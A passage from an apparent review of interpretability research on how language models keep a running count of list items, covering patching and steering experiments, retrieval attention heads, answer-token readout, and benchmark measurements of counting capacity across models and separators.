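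The numbers may still be present at the items when a model has no instruction to count. Shan and colleagues found that the average vectors for the first, second and later records stayed similar when they removed the opening instructions from their long prompts. Models may number items routinely and use those numbers only under some conditions.

### Transplanting a window of items

Dai and Fan independently tested the same idea with larger windows of items. They processed a recipient list and a donor list separately, and replaced the vectors at the recipient's last eight to twelve items with those from the donor's last items. They then added new items that were in neither list. The recipient's text stayed in the prompt. If the recipient has 30 items, the donor has 20 and 5 are added, a model that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer 25, and one that uses the text instead should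 answer 35.

With gpt-oss-20b, the answer exactly matched the number predicted from the donor in 10 of 13 cases and was off by at most one in 12 of the 13. The other two models matched exactly less often, gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20 cases and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Neither putting the recipient's own vectors back nor using a donor with the same count changed the answer, so the procedure alone does not change it. When Dai and Fan took the window from an earlier part of the donor list, the model continued from the count at that part. The transplanted items therefore carried their own running count rather than the donor's total.

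In gemma-4-26b, the answer was exact in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than the recipient's own, and off by one or more items in the eleven where it was higher. The model may still have used some information from the recipient's earlier items or text, but the test does not identify the source of the errors.

In gpt-oss-20b, windows of one, two or four items had no effect, but a window of eight did. In gemma-4-26b, the window had to include twelve items. Dai and Fan conclude that the model recomputes the count from the last eight to twelve items, not from a single one. This agrees with the failure of single-item copying in Qwen2.5 and rules out the strict update rule for these models too. It is less clear how a window of eight items can indicate a count of 30. Presumably each vector already contains a rough or partial number, and the next items combine several of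 these.

The transplant also had to start at an early layer. In gpt-oss-20b it worked on every trial pair when it started at any layer from 2 to 8 and continued upward, but on none when it started at layer 9 or later. The other two models had a similar limit. The count must therefore reach later items from the window early in the network.

The window also appears in tasks other than counting. Dai and Fan gave gemma-4-26b short histories in which objects swapped places twice. They replaced only the vectors at the text of the second swap, using vectors from a history with the same second swap but a different first one. The model then placed the affected objects where the other history had put them in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the set-up, compared with 13% to 39% when they put the original vectors back. It still reported the first swap correctly in every case. Recent positions thus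 seem to carry a summary of what has happened so far, which includes a count when the items are identical.

### Shifting the number with a difference vector

If the number is a separate part of an item's vector, it should be possible to change it without changing the item. Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors at each list position over many kinds of fruit, which gives one mean vector $\mu_i$ per position. To make the third apple act like a sixth, they added the difference between two of these means:

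$$h' = h + (\mu_6 - \mu_3)$$

When they applied such differences at layers 21 to 26 of Qwen2.5, the causal influence scores for the shifted answer were 0.69, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.60 for shifts of one, two, three and four places. Differences computed from fruit lists also worked on animal lists, with scores from 0.56 to 0.87 and an average accuracy of 68%. The model therefore represents the count at least partly separately from the kind of item, although the results varied considerably between kinds of animal.

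Shan and colleagues tried a related method to steer the count at the last of several scattered records, but it did not reliably change the answer. The additivity test also does not separate count from position. Each mean vector corresponds to both a count and a place in the list, so adding $\mu_6 - \mu_3$ could equally make the model treat the current place as the sixth.

### Lists with several kinds of item

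When a list contains more than one kind of item, the count for one kind can differ from the position in the list. Hasani and colleagues tested lists with the kinds in groups, such as two apples, three oranges and four peaches. Using CountScope, they found a count of 2 at the last apple, 3 at the last orange and 4 at the last peach, where a count of all the items would be 9. Across 500 arrangements, the count for the current kind had a much higher probability than the overall count.

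This is strong evidence against a plain position code, since the last peach is ninth in the list. The values are closer to the length of the current run, with some tolerance for short gaps, than to a total for each kind of item. When two apples, three oranges and then four more apples appeared, the value at the last apple was 4, not 6, because the count had restarted after the oranges. When only one different item separated the apples, the count continued.

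To answer 6 for the apples in that list, the model would have to add 2 and 4 somewhere else. It would also need an extra step to get the total number of fruits from separate counts. Models seem to differ in how well they do this on lists with some repeated kinds. Llama 3 scored 94.35% on questions about one named fruit when the question came last, but only 6.23% on the total. Qwen2.5 scored 88.13% on the named fruit and 91.96% on the total. Llama 3 may have failed on the total because it had only the separate counts to draw on, or because it interpreted the question as asking for the number of different kinds.

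### Commas carry the number too

Hasani and colleagues also applied CountScope to the commas, which carried the number more clearly than the items did, especially in lists of different fruits. The number 9 had a probability of 0.90 at the eighth comma of such a list and 0.12 at the ninth fruit. This would explain how Qwen2.5 can count nine different fruits correctly even though the later fruits hold no clear number.

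From the second comma on, the value at each comma was one higher than the number of items before it. The first comma mostly gave 1, but the second gave 3, the third gave 4, and so on up to 9 at the eighth. The causal mask prevents a comma from receiving information about the next item, but a comma in a list normally means that another item follows. The value at a comma therefore looks more like the next item's position than a count of the items already seen. In a complete list, the last comma still has the right total, because one item follows it.

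In continued counting, both items and commas contributed, and their relative importance varied by model. When the question came first, copying two items without the comma between them gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.58 in Qwen2.5 and 0.17 in Llama 3. Copying only the comma gave 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and 0.41 in Llama 3. Copying the items and the comma together gave the highest probability in both models.

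Hasani and colleagues tested what happens when the commas no longer match the items by copying the vectors of the first comma over those of every later one. The probability of the correct number fell by an average of 0.75 for identical items and 0.97 for different items. For identical items, the drop grew from 0.26 in lists of three to 1.00 in lists of six. They conclude that the output follows the commas and not the items. The drop alone doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show which number replaced the correct one. Ordinary text also never gives every comma the same vectors as the first, so some of the drop could come from the unnatural input.

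Changing the actual text avoids that problem. Hasani and colleagues removed the commas, deleted or repeated some of them, or replaced some with other separators. Accuracy on lists of identical items was as follows:

| Separators | Qwen2.5, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question first | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal commas | 91.67% | 91.67% | 94.44% | 94.44% |
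| None | 100% | 97.22% | 25.00% | 19.44% |
| Some deleted | 13.89% | 55.56% | 11.11% | 8.33% |
| Some repeated | 16.67% | 8.33% | 44.44% | 55.56% |
| Some replaced | 8.33% | 8.33% | 11.11% | 16.67% |

Qwen2.5 did slightly better without commas, but irregular commas caused errors even though the number of apples was unchanged. Llama 3 relied on commas much more. Extra commas did less harm when the items differed. Qwen2.5 still scored 76.57% with the question last, and Llama 3 scored 76.15%. A change from one fruit to another may help mark where one item ends and the next begins.

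Models also store quantities at punctuation in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, followed by a third string. The model normally predicts that the third string will end at the same length. When they replaced the vectors at the closing backticks with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. A closing mark is a convenient place for such a summary because everything it summarises comes before it.

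### Things or places in a list

In a list of identical items with regularly spaced commas, the third apple is also the third item, so no experiment on such a list can fully distinguish a count of apples from a numbering of list positions. Dai and Fan predicted the running count from the item vectors of six models with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99, but their lists were uniform, so vectors that encoded only token position would have given the same result.

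The other experiments suggest that models count the units a text presents as items, not tokens or words. Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5–32B lists in which some items had several words. When a list had an even number of items, 65% to 78% of answers matched the number of items, and at most 12.5% matched the number of pieces separated by spaces. When a list had an odd number of items, most answers were a nearby even number, so they matched neither.

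A different task gives similar evidence. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as who eats which food, and examined the vector at the end of a question about one of them. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The vector for a question about Carol was closer to the typical vector for a second fact than for a third in 96% to 99% of cases, in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Replacing that vector with one from another list often made the model answer with the fact at the corresponding place in its own list. These vectors encode a place in an order rather than a total, but the place is that of a fact, not of an individual name.

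A model can have a running count at every item without being able to find an item easily by its number. *The Position Curse* reports that models that struggle to locate the last few items of a list can count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly, with 96% accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B and 100% for the 9-billion-parameter version. If each item had a clear label that the model could search for, a model that can count the list should also find items by position easily.

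Dai and Fan also tested lists that mixed target items with distractors. In all six models, they could read the number of targets and the total length separately from the vectors, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent something other than length. But the formula that recovered the count in lists of identical items failed on the mixed lists, which means it did not measure a general count of target items. Dai and Fan had to fit a new formula for the mixed lists.

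## Where the count is read out to form the answer

The readout turns the running count at the items into an answer. Attention has to bring count information to the answer position, and later layers have to convert it into a number token.

### Three possible readouts

The simplest readout copies the running count at the last item, which equals the total. A model could also take the largest running count anywhere in the list. In an ordinary list this gives the same answer, since the last item has the largest count.

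Attention can approximate a maximum. If a head's matching score rises by $\beta$ for each step in the running count, the item with the largest count gets about $1-e^{-\beta}$ of the attention on the items, or 95% for $\beta = 3$. The head's output is therefore close to that item's vector.

A third readout gathers evidence from all the items. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $N$ items that hold the numbers 1 to $N$, it gets their average:

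$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

Each additional item raises this average by one half, so later layers could work out $N$ from it. This works only if each item already encodes its place in the count. If all items carry the same marker instead, the model has to add up the markers in another way, for example with the help of a reference token.

Replacing the vectors at the last item of a target list with those from the last item of a source list can distinguish these readouts. Suppose the target has $N_t$ items and the source has $N_s$. Copying the last item's number gives $N_s$. Taking the largest number gives $\max(N_s, N_t-1)$, because $N_t-1$ is the largest number left among the target's own items. Averaging gives $N_t + 2(N_s-N_t)/N_t$. Adding up equal markers still gives $N_t$, because the replacement marker equals the original.

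| Readout | 7-item source, 3-item target | 3-item source, 7-item target |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last number | 7 | 3 |
| Take the largest number | 7 | 6 |
| Average the numbers | about 5.7 | about 5.9 |
| Add up equal markers | 3 | 7 |

### Swapping the last items of two lists

Hasani and colleagues made such swaps between lists of two to nine identical items. The answer tended to match the source's count when the source list was longer, and to be one less than the target's count when it was shorter. When they swapped the last two items, the answer was close to the larger of $N_s$ and $N_t-2$. They conclude that the model retrieves the largest running count in the list.

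Of the four readouts in the table, only the maximum fits both columns. The evidence against averaging comes mainly from the longer sources, because averaging would also give about 6 in the right-hand column.

The rule fits longer sources better than shorter ones. When the question came before the list, the causal influence scores for longer sources were 0.54 for one swapped item and 0.80 for two. For shorter sources they were 0.25 and 0.49. The commas may explain part of this difference, because the last comma already holds the total and stays in place when only the last item is swapped. If the model also reads the commas, a longer source can still raise the answer, but a shorter one may leave it unchanged.

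Further results for Qwen2.5, which combine longer and shorter sources, support a role for the commas. When Hasani and colleagues swapped two items but not the comma between them, the predicted answer had an average probability of 0.52 and the original answer 0.43. When they also swapped the comma, the probabilities were 0.91 and 0.00. A strict maximum over items and commas does not fit the results perfectly either. After the larger swap, the next comma back still holds $N_t-1$, yet the model rarely gave that number when the predicted answer was smaller. The combined causal influence score for the larger swap, 0.95, is also higher than both separate scores for two items, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain.

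When the question came after the list, the scores were only 0.05 to 0.32. The maximum rule therefore explains little about how the model answers prompts in that order. Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that counted shapes in images, followed the rule more closely, with scores of 0.66 to 0.89 across two kinds of prompt.

### Attention to the last item does not guarantee an accurate count

A model can read from the end of a sequence and still not get the right total. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In a typical 40-letter sequence, one target might appear 22 times and the other 18. A model could solve the task by keeping a running difference between the two counts and copying its value from the last turn.

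Xue and colleagues estimated how much a letter at each position moved the model's final preference. An exact running difference would give every position the same weight. In direct answers from seven models, the last letters had far more weight than the others, though there was a small peak at the start. Attention from the answer position was also strongest on the last letter in the four models where they measured it.

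The models attended to the last item, where a finished tally could be, but their answers did not reflect an accurate count. In all but the two easiest conditions, they gave the correct letter a worse average score than an uninformed guess would. The task differs from counting a list because it asks for a comparison and spreads the letters over many turns, but it still shows that attention to the last item is weak evidence that a model is copying a correct count.

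### Gathering records from a long text

Shan and colleagues found signs of the third readout when the items were far apart. They placed records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" in essays of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many records there were. The models answered directly after the prefix "Total:". The researchers then looked for attention heads that attended from the end of this prefix to many records at once.

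They ranked the heads by a broad retrieval score. If a head gives record $j$ the attention $m_j$, then $M$ is the total over all $N$ records and $p_j = m_j/M$ is each record's share. The score is

$$B = \frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares, and $e^H$ is the effective number of records that the head attends to. If the head divides its attention evenly among five records, $e^H$ is 5. If there are ten records and a head gives them 60% of its attention in total, its score is 0.6 when that attention is spread evenly over all ten, 0.3 when it is spread evenly over only five, and 0.06 when it all goes to one. A high score therefore requires both a lot of attention to the records and wide coverage of them.

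The 32 highest-scoring of Qwen's 1,152 heads effectively covered 81.2% of the records on average, and Gemma's top six covered 80.3%. The high-scoring heads were mainly in layers 22 to 29 of 36 in Qwen and layers 30 to 36 of 42 in Gemma. A head that copied from the last record or selected the largest count would effectively cover far fewer records.

Attention weights alone do not show that the model uses the information an attention head collects, so Shan and colleagues intervened at three stages, which they call form, retrieve and consolidate.

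In the Form stage, the model builds vectors that carry count information at the records. The researchers replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, then restored the original record vectors at one layer. They also put vectors from the altered text into the intact passage. They took the model's answer to be the average of the numbers 1 to 10, weighted by the probability it gave each, and measured the error as a share of the true count. At layer 1, these substitutions changed the error by 47% to 50%. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

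Patching at layer 1 nearly restores the records' original words, so the large effect there shows that the answer depends on the records, but not that it depends on running counts. Restoring only the final token of each record changed the error by at most 1.5 percentage points, even though the probe had decoded the running count at that token. The answer evidently depends on information from the rest of each record too.

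Heads at the answer position then retrieve information from the records. On passages with one to five records, Shan and colleagues set the outputs of the selected heads to zero at this position. This changed the model's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. Among prompts that Qwen had answered correctly, zeroing the selected heads made 67.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.8% for random heads. In Gemma the figures were 33.3% and 12.5%.

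This is good evidence that the heads matter, but some of them come after the layers in which the records matter. Qwen's selected heads continue to layer 29, although changing the records after layer 23 has little effect. The gap is wider in Gemma, where the records stop mattering after layer 18 and most of the selected heads are in layers 30 to 36. Gemma's later layers reuse attention keys and values computed in layers 23 and 24, which narrows the gap, but those layers still come after layer 18. Some count information may have moved from the records to other positions before these heads read it.

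Finally, the model consolidates the information into a total in the vector at the answer position. Shan and colleagues swapped this vector between prompts that had different counts and that the model had answered correctly. When they swapped it at the final layer, the answer matched the count from the prompt that supplied the vector in 23 of 24 cases in Qwen and in all 26 in Gemma. This is expected at that depth, because the final vector goes almost directly to the output layer.

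A more informative test connects the stages. The researchers restored the record vectors in early layers, then removed three count-related directions either from the output of selected heads or from the answer vector a few layers later. Removing them from the heads raised the error by 12.6 percentage points in Qwen and 9.8 in Gemma, relative to removing unrelated directions of similar size. Removing them from the answer vector raised it by 53.9 and 52.0 points. Count information therefore seems to also reach the answer position by routes other than the selected heads. The test covered only seven Qwen heads and two Gemma heads, so other retrieval heads could account for part of the difference.

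If only some items count, the readout must also select the right ones. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) identifies attention heads that could help with this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These heads, mostly in the middle layers, encode a condition such as "is this fruit?" and pick out the items that meet it. Later steps reduce the selected items to one answer. However, when Shan and colleagues mixed city and flower records and asked for one kind, removing the broad retrieval heads had a weaker and less consistent effect. The models had answered only 25% and 29% of these prompts correctly before the removal, so accuracy had little room to fall.

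Broad retrieval and the maximum rule may describe different situations, since the evidence for the maximum rule is from lists of at most nine adjacent items and the evidence for broad retrieval is from records scattered through a long text. Different heads in the same model could also read out the count in different ways. Swapping the last records between two long passages would help test whether the maximum rule also applies to scattered records.

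### The answer leaves through a general number channel

Dai and Fan could change the answer by replacing the whole vector at the answer position with one from another prompt, but not by moving the vector along a probe's count direction. In their six models, the coordinate along that direction made up only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between the vectors for two counts. When they transplanted everything except this coordinate, the answer changed as often as when they transplanted the full vector.

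The part that determines the answer lies in what they call the answer-token subspace. The output layer's rows for the number tokens span this subspace. If $P$ projects a vector onto it, the transplant is

$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Transplanting the subspace at the last layer changed the first token of the answer to the donor's in every informative case in five of the six models. Transplanting everything outside the subspace never did, although that part held 74% to 99% of the squared difference. When Dai and Fan removed the subspace, at most 6 of 20 answers survived in any model. In gemma-4-26b, transplanting the subspace made the donor's digit score higher than the other digits, but the model then produced a token that was not a digit.

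Part of this result follows from the algebra, since those same rows determine the number tokens' scores. To check whether the channel was specific to counting, Dai and Fan had the models copy a number from the prompt or look up a number by name, and the transplants gave the same results. In all three tasks, a full transplant reliably carried the answer only from a late layer onward. In llama-3.3-70b, this was layer 68 of 80 for counting and copying, and layer 65 for lookup. The models therefore use a general output channel for numbers, and the counting-specific computation happens before it.

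This conversion was partly visible in gpt-oss-120b. Starting at layer 20 of 36, the answer could be transferred, but mostly through directions outside the answer-token subspace. It moved into that subspace at layer 27.

When Dai and Fan gradually blended one count's last-layer vector into another's, the model's top answer switched about halfway, usually without passing through the numbers in between. Among 79 suitable pairs, an intermediate number more than two away from both original answers became the top answer only once. By this stage, the model is selecting among number tokens, so pushing its vector slightly towards "more" won't necessarily increase the answer by one.

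### Shifting the count at every item

Edits made earlier, at the items, changed the answer in some models. Dai and Fan shifted the count-related part of the vectors at all items from a chosen point in the list onward. For instance, the twentieth item could receive the part that belonged to the twenty-third. They used shifts of up to eight items in either direction and tested four depths in each model. The table gives the slope at the most responsive depth, where a slope of 1 would mean that the answer moved by the full size of the shift.

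| Model | Layer | Change in the answer per item of shift | Random edit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The answer followed the shift only partway, and only in the first three models, the same ones in which transplanting the last eight to twelve items carried a count forward. Shifts had no effect after the answer had formed or at the earliest depth, where later layers probably recomputed the count from other information. Near the middle of the network, the readout in these three models therefore seems to take count information from the items.

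A readout that copied the last number or took the largest one should give a slope close to 1 for upward shifts. The lower slopes suggest the edit missed some of the information the model uses. The edit changed the items but not the separators, which may still have held the original count.

The other three models barely responded to the edit. They may read the items at a layer between the four that Dai and Fan tested, or use a route that the edit did not affect. For these models, the evidence that the answer depends on running counts at the items is only correlational.

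### Why some edits move the answer and others fail

Shan and colleagues tried and failed to steer the count at the last record. They fitted a direction on passages with ten records, then added or subtracted it at every token of the last record in ten passages with three records, one layer at a time. Gemma's answers never changed. Pushing Qwen's count upward at layers 19 and 21 changed its answer seven times, but six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. Random directions also lowered the count.

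This seems to contradict Hasani and colleagues' additivity test, in which adding the difference between two average item vectors moved the answer towards the intended number, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | Position and depth | Part of the vector changed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani and colleagues | One item, layers 21–26 of 28 together | Full difference between two average vectors | Moved towards the intended number |
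| Dai and Fan | All items from a chosen point, one depth at a time | Several count-related directions | Moved partway in three of six models |
| Dai and Fan | Answer position, one depth at a time | One probe direction | Almost none |
| Shan and colleagues | Last record, one layer at a time | One probe direction | No reliable change |

The most likely reason that only some of the edits worked is that they used different kinds of direction. Both unsuccessful edits used a single line fitted to predict every count, while both successful ones used differences between the model's actual vectors at different counts. These vectors follow a curve through several dimensions, so a single line can predict the count well and still miss most of what changes from one count to the next. In Dai and Fan's models, removing the single probe direction from the answer vector left all 20 test answers unchanged.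 In Shan and colleagues' models, removing three count-related directions caused large errors.

A result from InternVL2-1B, a model that reads images, fits this explanation. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that steering the model with a probe improved its counting on all four synthetic datasets, as long as the edit was not too strong. The steering direction was the difference between the probe's directions for the true count and for a baseline count, so it was specific to the correction needed and required knowing the true count in advance.

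The data used to fit the direction may also have contributed to the failure. Neither of Shan and colleagues' models correctly answered any of the ten-record passages set aside for testing, so a direction fitted on passages of that length may not match the one the models use for three records. The number of edited positions is a less convincing explanation, because if the readout averages three records evenly, raising the last record's number by three would still raise the total by two. The order of the prompt does not explain the failure, since the instruction to count came before the passage.

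Edits that change a model's answer may not control it precisely. Ait Hou and colleagues steered three models with average vectors for different counts, to correct a tendency to give even numbers for lists of odd length. At best, this corrected 28% to 43% of the errors, but it also made some correct answers wrong. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 100% to 35% on a set of lists it had previously counted correctly.

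The findings on how deep in the network edits work are harder to reconcile. Hasani and colleagues changed the answer by editing an item from layer 21 of 28 onward, about three quarters of the way through. Dai and Fan's edits had their strongest effect near the middle, and in Qwen3-8B the records had little influence after layer 23 of 36. Qwen2.5-7B may read short lists unusually late, or editing six layers together may have an effect that editing one layer cannot have. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could test the same average-vector edit on both short lists and scattered records, first one layer at a time and then over several layers together.

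## How accuracy falls as the count grows

Most of the experiments on running counts used lists that the models could count. To find out how models fail, researchers lengthen the list until the answers go wrong. Dai and Fan did this with lists of identical items for their 205 commercial and open-weight models.

### Measuring the limit

In their basic prompt, Dai and Fan ask the model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence, then give the sequence, a row of a's separated by commas and spaces. They instruct the model to return a single integer. They ask once at every length, starting with one item, and mark a reply right only if the count is exact.

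The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of the limit. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model made an early slip and then answered correctly at some greater length. Dai and Fan therefore fit two accuracy rates to the whole record, $p_1$ up to a cut and $p_2$ beyond it, with $p_1 > \tfrac12 > p_2$. Suppose there are $n$ lengths and the cut comes after the $k$-th, with $c_1$ right answers before it and $c_2$ after it. The log-likelihood of the record is then

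$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$. The counting capacity is the cut with the highest likelihood. They accept it only if two rates improve the log-likelihood over a single rate by more than $\ln n$. The capacity is thus the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not.

A model is unlikely to reach a high capacity by guessing. If it picked at random among four values, one of them the true count, it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

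There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models with reasoning both off and on. In 256 of the measurements, the model reached its limit by giving wrong answers. In most of the others, it ran out of output tokens first, so those measurements give only a lower bound on its capacity. The median capacity was 50 items, whether reasoning was off or on, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

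| Model | Developer | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 54 (reasoning off), 51 (on) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 94 (off), 96 (on) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 179 (off), 132 (on) |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 317 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 352 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 618 (off), 622 (on) |

Newer models do not always have a higher counting capacity. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 158 items with reasoning off, about a quarter of its predecessor's capacity, and Opus 4.8 reached 133. Across all models, the median capacity was 35 items for those released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Dai and Fan describe this as a 1.6-fold rise since 2023, but they had only four models from that year. The median has roughly doubled since 2024.

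The median context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew much faster, from about 12,000 tokens in the 2023 group to a million in the 2026 group. The median model starts to miscount after filling 0.045% of its window, so a lack of room does not explain the errors. Capacity tends to rise with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 103 models with public total parameter counts.

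Capacity also correlates with time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The correlation holds after controlling for general capability (partial correlation 0.74 across 24 models). Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks. The later Opus models, whose capacity fell sharply, were not included because they had no METR score.

### How abrupt the fall is

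Accuracy falls sharply near the limit. Dai and Fan retested ten models five times each at lengths near their limits, pooled the results and averaged them over neighbouring lengths. In the nine models where they could measure the width of the drop, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 items, or about a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5 was still right at least 80% of the time at 313 items, but at most 20% of the time at 345.

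The width of the drop in accuracy ranged from 5% of the capacity in GPT-5.4 to 43% in GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, accuracy fell over nine items. Averaging alone would make an instant drop look seven items wide, so these two models go from mostly right to mostly wrong almost at once.

The limit is also fairly stable. In the nine rescanned models that offer no control over random sampling, the five estimates of the limit had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its value, even though a model often counted a given length correctly in one scan and wrongly in the next. Scans that began with short lists varied more, and five such scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave limits of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394 items. A single scan can be 20–30% away from the others, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that their limits differ.

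### Errors past the limit

Wrong answers cluster at certain distances from the true count. Many are off by a constant amount, most often between one and five items. For lists longer than about 100 items, Dai and Fan also found many answers that were exactly 100 too high or too low, and others that were exactly 50 too low. Answers that miss by more than ten tend to be round numbers, whatever the length of the list.

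*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) reports that four models also tended to give round numbers when they counted lists of different items. More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with the roughly one tenth expected if the answers were spread evenly.

A model whose answer is off by exactly 100 could have formed the right count and then written the wrong first digit. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the answer as an ordinary integer, in English words, as four digits separated by spaces, or as the last digit alone. Seven model configurations followed the instructions well enough to compare. With words, the capacity was 0.80 to 1.28 times its value with integers, with a median of 1.00. The other formats did not shift the capacity in a consistent direction either.

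Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only one of the seven models to make errors of exactly 100, and it made them in every format that asked for the whole number. Past its limit, its answer was 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with integers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. For a list of 297 items, for example, it wrote "one hundred ninety-seven". When asked for the last digit alone, it was right in 233 of 240 trials on lists of up to 479 items.

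Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore did not drop the hundred while writing its final answer. The result is also evidence against a simple loss of precision, which would make the last digit unreliable first. However, the model reasons before it answers, using a median of 1,800 tokens per question, so it may have dropped the hundred in its reasoning text. Among models that answer directly, gemma-4-26b shows the closest parallel. Its most common error was answering ten too low, which accounted for 11 of its 49 errors with integers and 14 of its 42 with words.

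The pattern of errors is distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan tested the models that a reseller offered under eight Claude model names. All eight had a capacity of 460 to 480 and made the same errors at the same lengths, although the real models' capacities ranged from 92 to 622. The reseller confirmed that it used a single Opus-class model for all eight names.

### Symbols and separators

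Changing the repeated letter or the separator can shift a model's counting limit severalfold. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven encodings, such as replacing "a" with "x" or a Chinese character, or replacing the comma with a space. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

| Model | Letter a, commas | Chinese character, commas | Letter a, spaces | Letter a, vertical bars | Letter a, section signs |
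|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 53 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 214 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 219 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 69 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

The section sign cut capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models but changed it by at most 6% in three others. Spaces had a more consistent effect, lowering capacity in 15 models. A mechanism that counted items regardless of their form would not be affected in this way. This sensitivity to form fits evidence from Hasani and colleagues that models keep count information at the separators.

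Despite these shifts, a model that counts far under one encoding usually counts far under the others. Dai and Fan found that differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50% to 88%), while the encoding accounted for 6%. The remaining 18% combines random variation with cases where an encoding affects some models more than others.

The 77% depends on which models are compared. These 16 models had median capacities from 12 to 295, so differences between models were bound to account for most of the variance. Among six open-weight models with medians between 27 and 75, the model accounted for only 39% of the variance and the encoding for 30%.

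The number of tokens per item explained 1% of the variation within the 16 models. In one model, the section sign cut capacity by three quarters but added only a tenth of a token per item.

### The kind of thing counted

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on what the items are. They made lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, separated by vertical bars. No list contained duplicates or items to exclude from the count, and the question came after the list. They made 20 lists of each kind in each of four length ranges, from 7–17 items up to 550–650. For each model, they report the semantic gap, the difference in accuracy between the kinds of item it counted best and worst.

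| Model | Semantic gap | With a tag around every item |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 points | 25 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 points | 2.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6 points | 7.5 points |

The headline figure of over 40% applies only to o3. With 80 lists per kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about ten points between the best and worst of six equally difficult kinds. The gap is therefore convincing evidence of an effect for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, uncertain evidence for DeepSeek-V3, and no evidence for Kimi K2.

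The gap does not seem to come from difficulty in telling the items apart. Apart from o3, the models were better at copying a list with a tag around each item than at counting it, and putting the tags into the list in advance left the gap unchanged in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The complexity of the items does not explain the gap either. Symbols averaged fewer than three tokens each but were harder to count than phone numbers, which averaged more than seven. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave every kind of list the same number of tokens instead of the same number of items, all four models still had gaps above 25 points.

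It is less clear that the items' meaning causes the gap. Shuffling the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of its meaning, changed accuracy substantially, but it made little difference when the prompt named the separator. Without that hint, shuffled items may have been harder to recognise as items. The gap may therefore depend more on which tokens the items contain than on what they mean.

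The choice of lengths may also have affected the size of the gap. One range was 85–115 items, and o3's capacity for identical letters is 103, so even a small difference in capacity between kinds of item would turn many right answers into wrong ones. Dai and Fan put the other three models' capacities well outside that range. This might help explain why Ríos-García and colleagues found the largest gap in o3. Testing every length for each kind of item would show whether it does.

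### Different errors on identical lists

On lists of different items, errors begin at much lower counts, and their pattern varies from model to model. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the same lists of 3 to 15 space-separated items. All the models except R1-Distill, which reasons before answering, answered without a written tally. The table compares accuracy at even lengths (10, 12 and 14) and odd lengths (11, 13 and 15) across all kinds of items. The other columns show accuracy across all lengths for the kinds named.

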